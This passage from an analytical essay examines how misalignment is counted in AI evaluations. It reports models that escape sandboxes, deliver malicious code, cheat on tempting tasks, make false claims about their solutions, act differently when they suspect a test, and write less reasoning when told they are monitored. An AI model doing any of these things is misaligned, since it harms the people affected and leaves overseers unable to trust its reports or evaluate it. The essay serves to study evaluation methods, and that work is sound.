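*error-incoherence = 1 − p*

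An agent that sabotages 5% of its jobs scores 0.95, the same as an honest agent that accidentally fails 5% of them, so the measure doesn't distinguish deliberate failures from accidents when both are rare. This limitation doesn't account for the finding about long reasoning. Models generally failed more often on the questions they reasoned about longest, and by this formula alone, that should have made their errors look more consistent.

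The behaviour of a newer agent on much longer tasks is harder to explain as accidental. Järviniemi and colleagues found that as Mythos 5 continued with its task, it became more likely to describe the maintainer as simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. Its invalid reasons all favoured carrying on, whereas random mistakes should sometimes have favoured stopping.

They suspect that training favoured completing tasks, but call their evidence indirect. If they are right, this is the kind of bias that Hägele and colleagues expected from faulty rewards. Even then, the consistency wouldn't show whether the model knew.

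### When a model suspects a test

A more aware model is also more likely to notice that it is being tested, which can distort the results in either direction. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a model may attack more readily than it would in real use if it thinks its surroundings are simulated. A model may also behave better than it otherwise would if it thinks someone is testing its alignment.

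GPT-6 Astra is an example of the first problem. In 89% of runs in AISI's simulated scenarios, it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It was right, so when it attacked in those runs, it can't have known it was harming anyone. It was still acting outside its task, so it may have known its developer would object.

If a model in real use sincerely but wrongly believed that it was being tested, the harm it caused to real people would be a mistake under the short definition. Greater alertness to tests could therefore move some harms from misalignment to mistakes, the reverse of the shift in the table of 100 harms.

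Recent Claude models show the second problem. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of AISI's runs and considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2%. Later Claude models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer, but they considered far more often that they might be in a test. AISI could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from suspicion of being tested.

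The same doubt applies to Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in controlled tests the model was less prone to escape from sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a model can access.

Suppose an older model escaped in 40% of test scenarios, always by mistake, and its successor escaped in 3%, always knowingly. Misalignment would have risen from 0% to 3% of scenarios, while escapes fell by more than 90%. Few developers would consider the successor worse overall, but it is an improvement only if escapes also become rarer outside tests.

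A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs of a UK government test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). To see how much this could matter, suppose that a model is equally suspicious in sandbox tests and escapes in 3% of them:

*3% = 0.96 × (escape rate when suspicious) + 0.04 × (escape rate when not)*

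If suspicion makes no difference, the model escapes in 3% of runs whether or not it is suspicious. If it never escapes while suspicious, it escapes in 75% of the runs where it suspects nothing. The second case is extreme, since a model can consider a possibility without believing it, but a low overall escape rate can't rule it out when the model is unsuspecting in so few runs.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether suspecting a test affects what its models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's finding that readings of Mythos 5.2's internals connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figure was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company barely estimates how those choices changed, so readers can't tell whether suspicion made the model behave better or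 worse, or by how much.

A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 does estimate the effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts a model to cheat and added one line to the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

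The line didn't forbid cheating, so Fable 5.2 probably had information that someone judging its behaviour would disapprove. Without the line, it cheated less than Fable 5.1, but there is better evidence that when it did cheat, it did so knowingly. Fable 5.1 might have cheated more often in good faith, or it might have known and not cared who was watching. peralice, who calls the work very tentative, also found that Fable 5.2 exploited a flawed task that wasn't designed as a trap and made false claims about some of its solutions.

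More realistic tests would help, and AISI has made some progress. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a simulated workplace in which researchers ran real coding tasks. Three Claude models could not reliably distinguish these runs from real use, but when the task was itself an alignment test, they still could if asked. This is a particular problem for the short definition, because testers have to make the harm obvious to find out whether a model causes it knowingly, and obvious harm may be what lets the model recognize the test.

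### The advantage of an uninformed model

A developer's choice of what to tell a model can also change its misalignment count. Suppose two companies run the same grid agent, and each has ten occasions a year on which a worn line would burn out under a normal load. One company doesn't give its agent the maintenance reports, so the agent causes ten power cuts, all of them mistakes. The other company puts the reports in the prompt, and its agent protects the line eight times and knowingly overloads it twice, which counts as two cases of misalignment.

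| | Power cuts | Mistakes | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that withholds the reports | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Company that provides them | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A ranking by misalignment would rate the company with five times as many power cuts as the better one. If a finding of misalignment also led to an expensive investigation, the company that warned its agent would bear that expense because it gave the warning. The precise definition gives the same ranking, because a report that nobody gave the agent is an extrinsic reason. Under that definition, the agent of the company that withheld the reports would count as misaligned only if training had taught it to ignore them.

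A court could look beyond the agent and consider why the company withheld information, as the Supreme Court did when Pentalpha didn't tell its lawyer that it had copied the fryer. Google DeepMind's rule classifies what the AI system did, so someone applying it would have to consider the company's reasons separately.

Some companies might instead prefer to call a power cut misalignment, because they could then blame a rogue model. Calling it a mistake suggests that engineers tested the agent poorly or left out a report. Such a company could fill the prompt with hundreds of warnings, so that almost any harm the agent caused would go against one of them, even if the agent had lost track of that warning.

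Companies can also lower their figures by making tests easy to recognise or by looking less hard for evidence of what a model knew. That evidence may become scarcer even if companies do neither. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing any working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. OpenAI also found that agents write much less reasoning when told they are being monitored. If a model can plan a harmful act without writing about it, investigators who rely on its chain of thought may record harm it caused knowingly as a mistake.

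Publishing total harms next to the number a model caused knowingly would remove much of the advantage of keeping it uninformed. Replaying the mistakes with the missing information supplied would remove more of that advantage. If the uninformed grid agent still overloads the line in two of ten replays after reading the maintenance report, it is no better aligned than its rival's agent, and the other eight power cuts happened because its company didn't pass on the reports.
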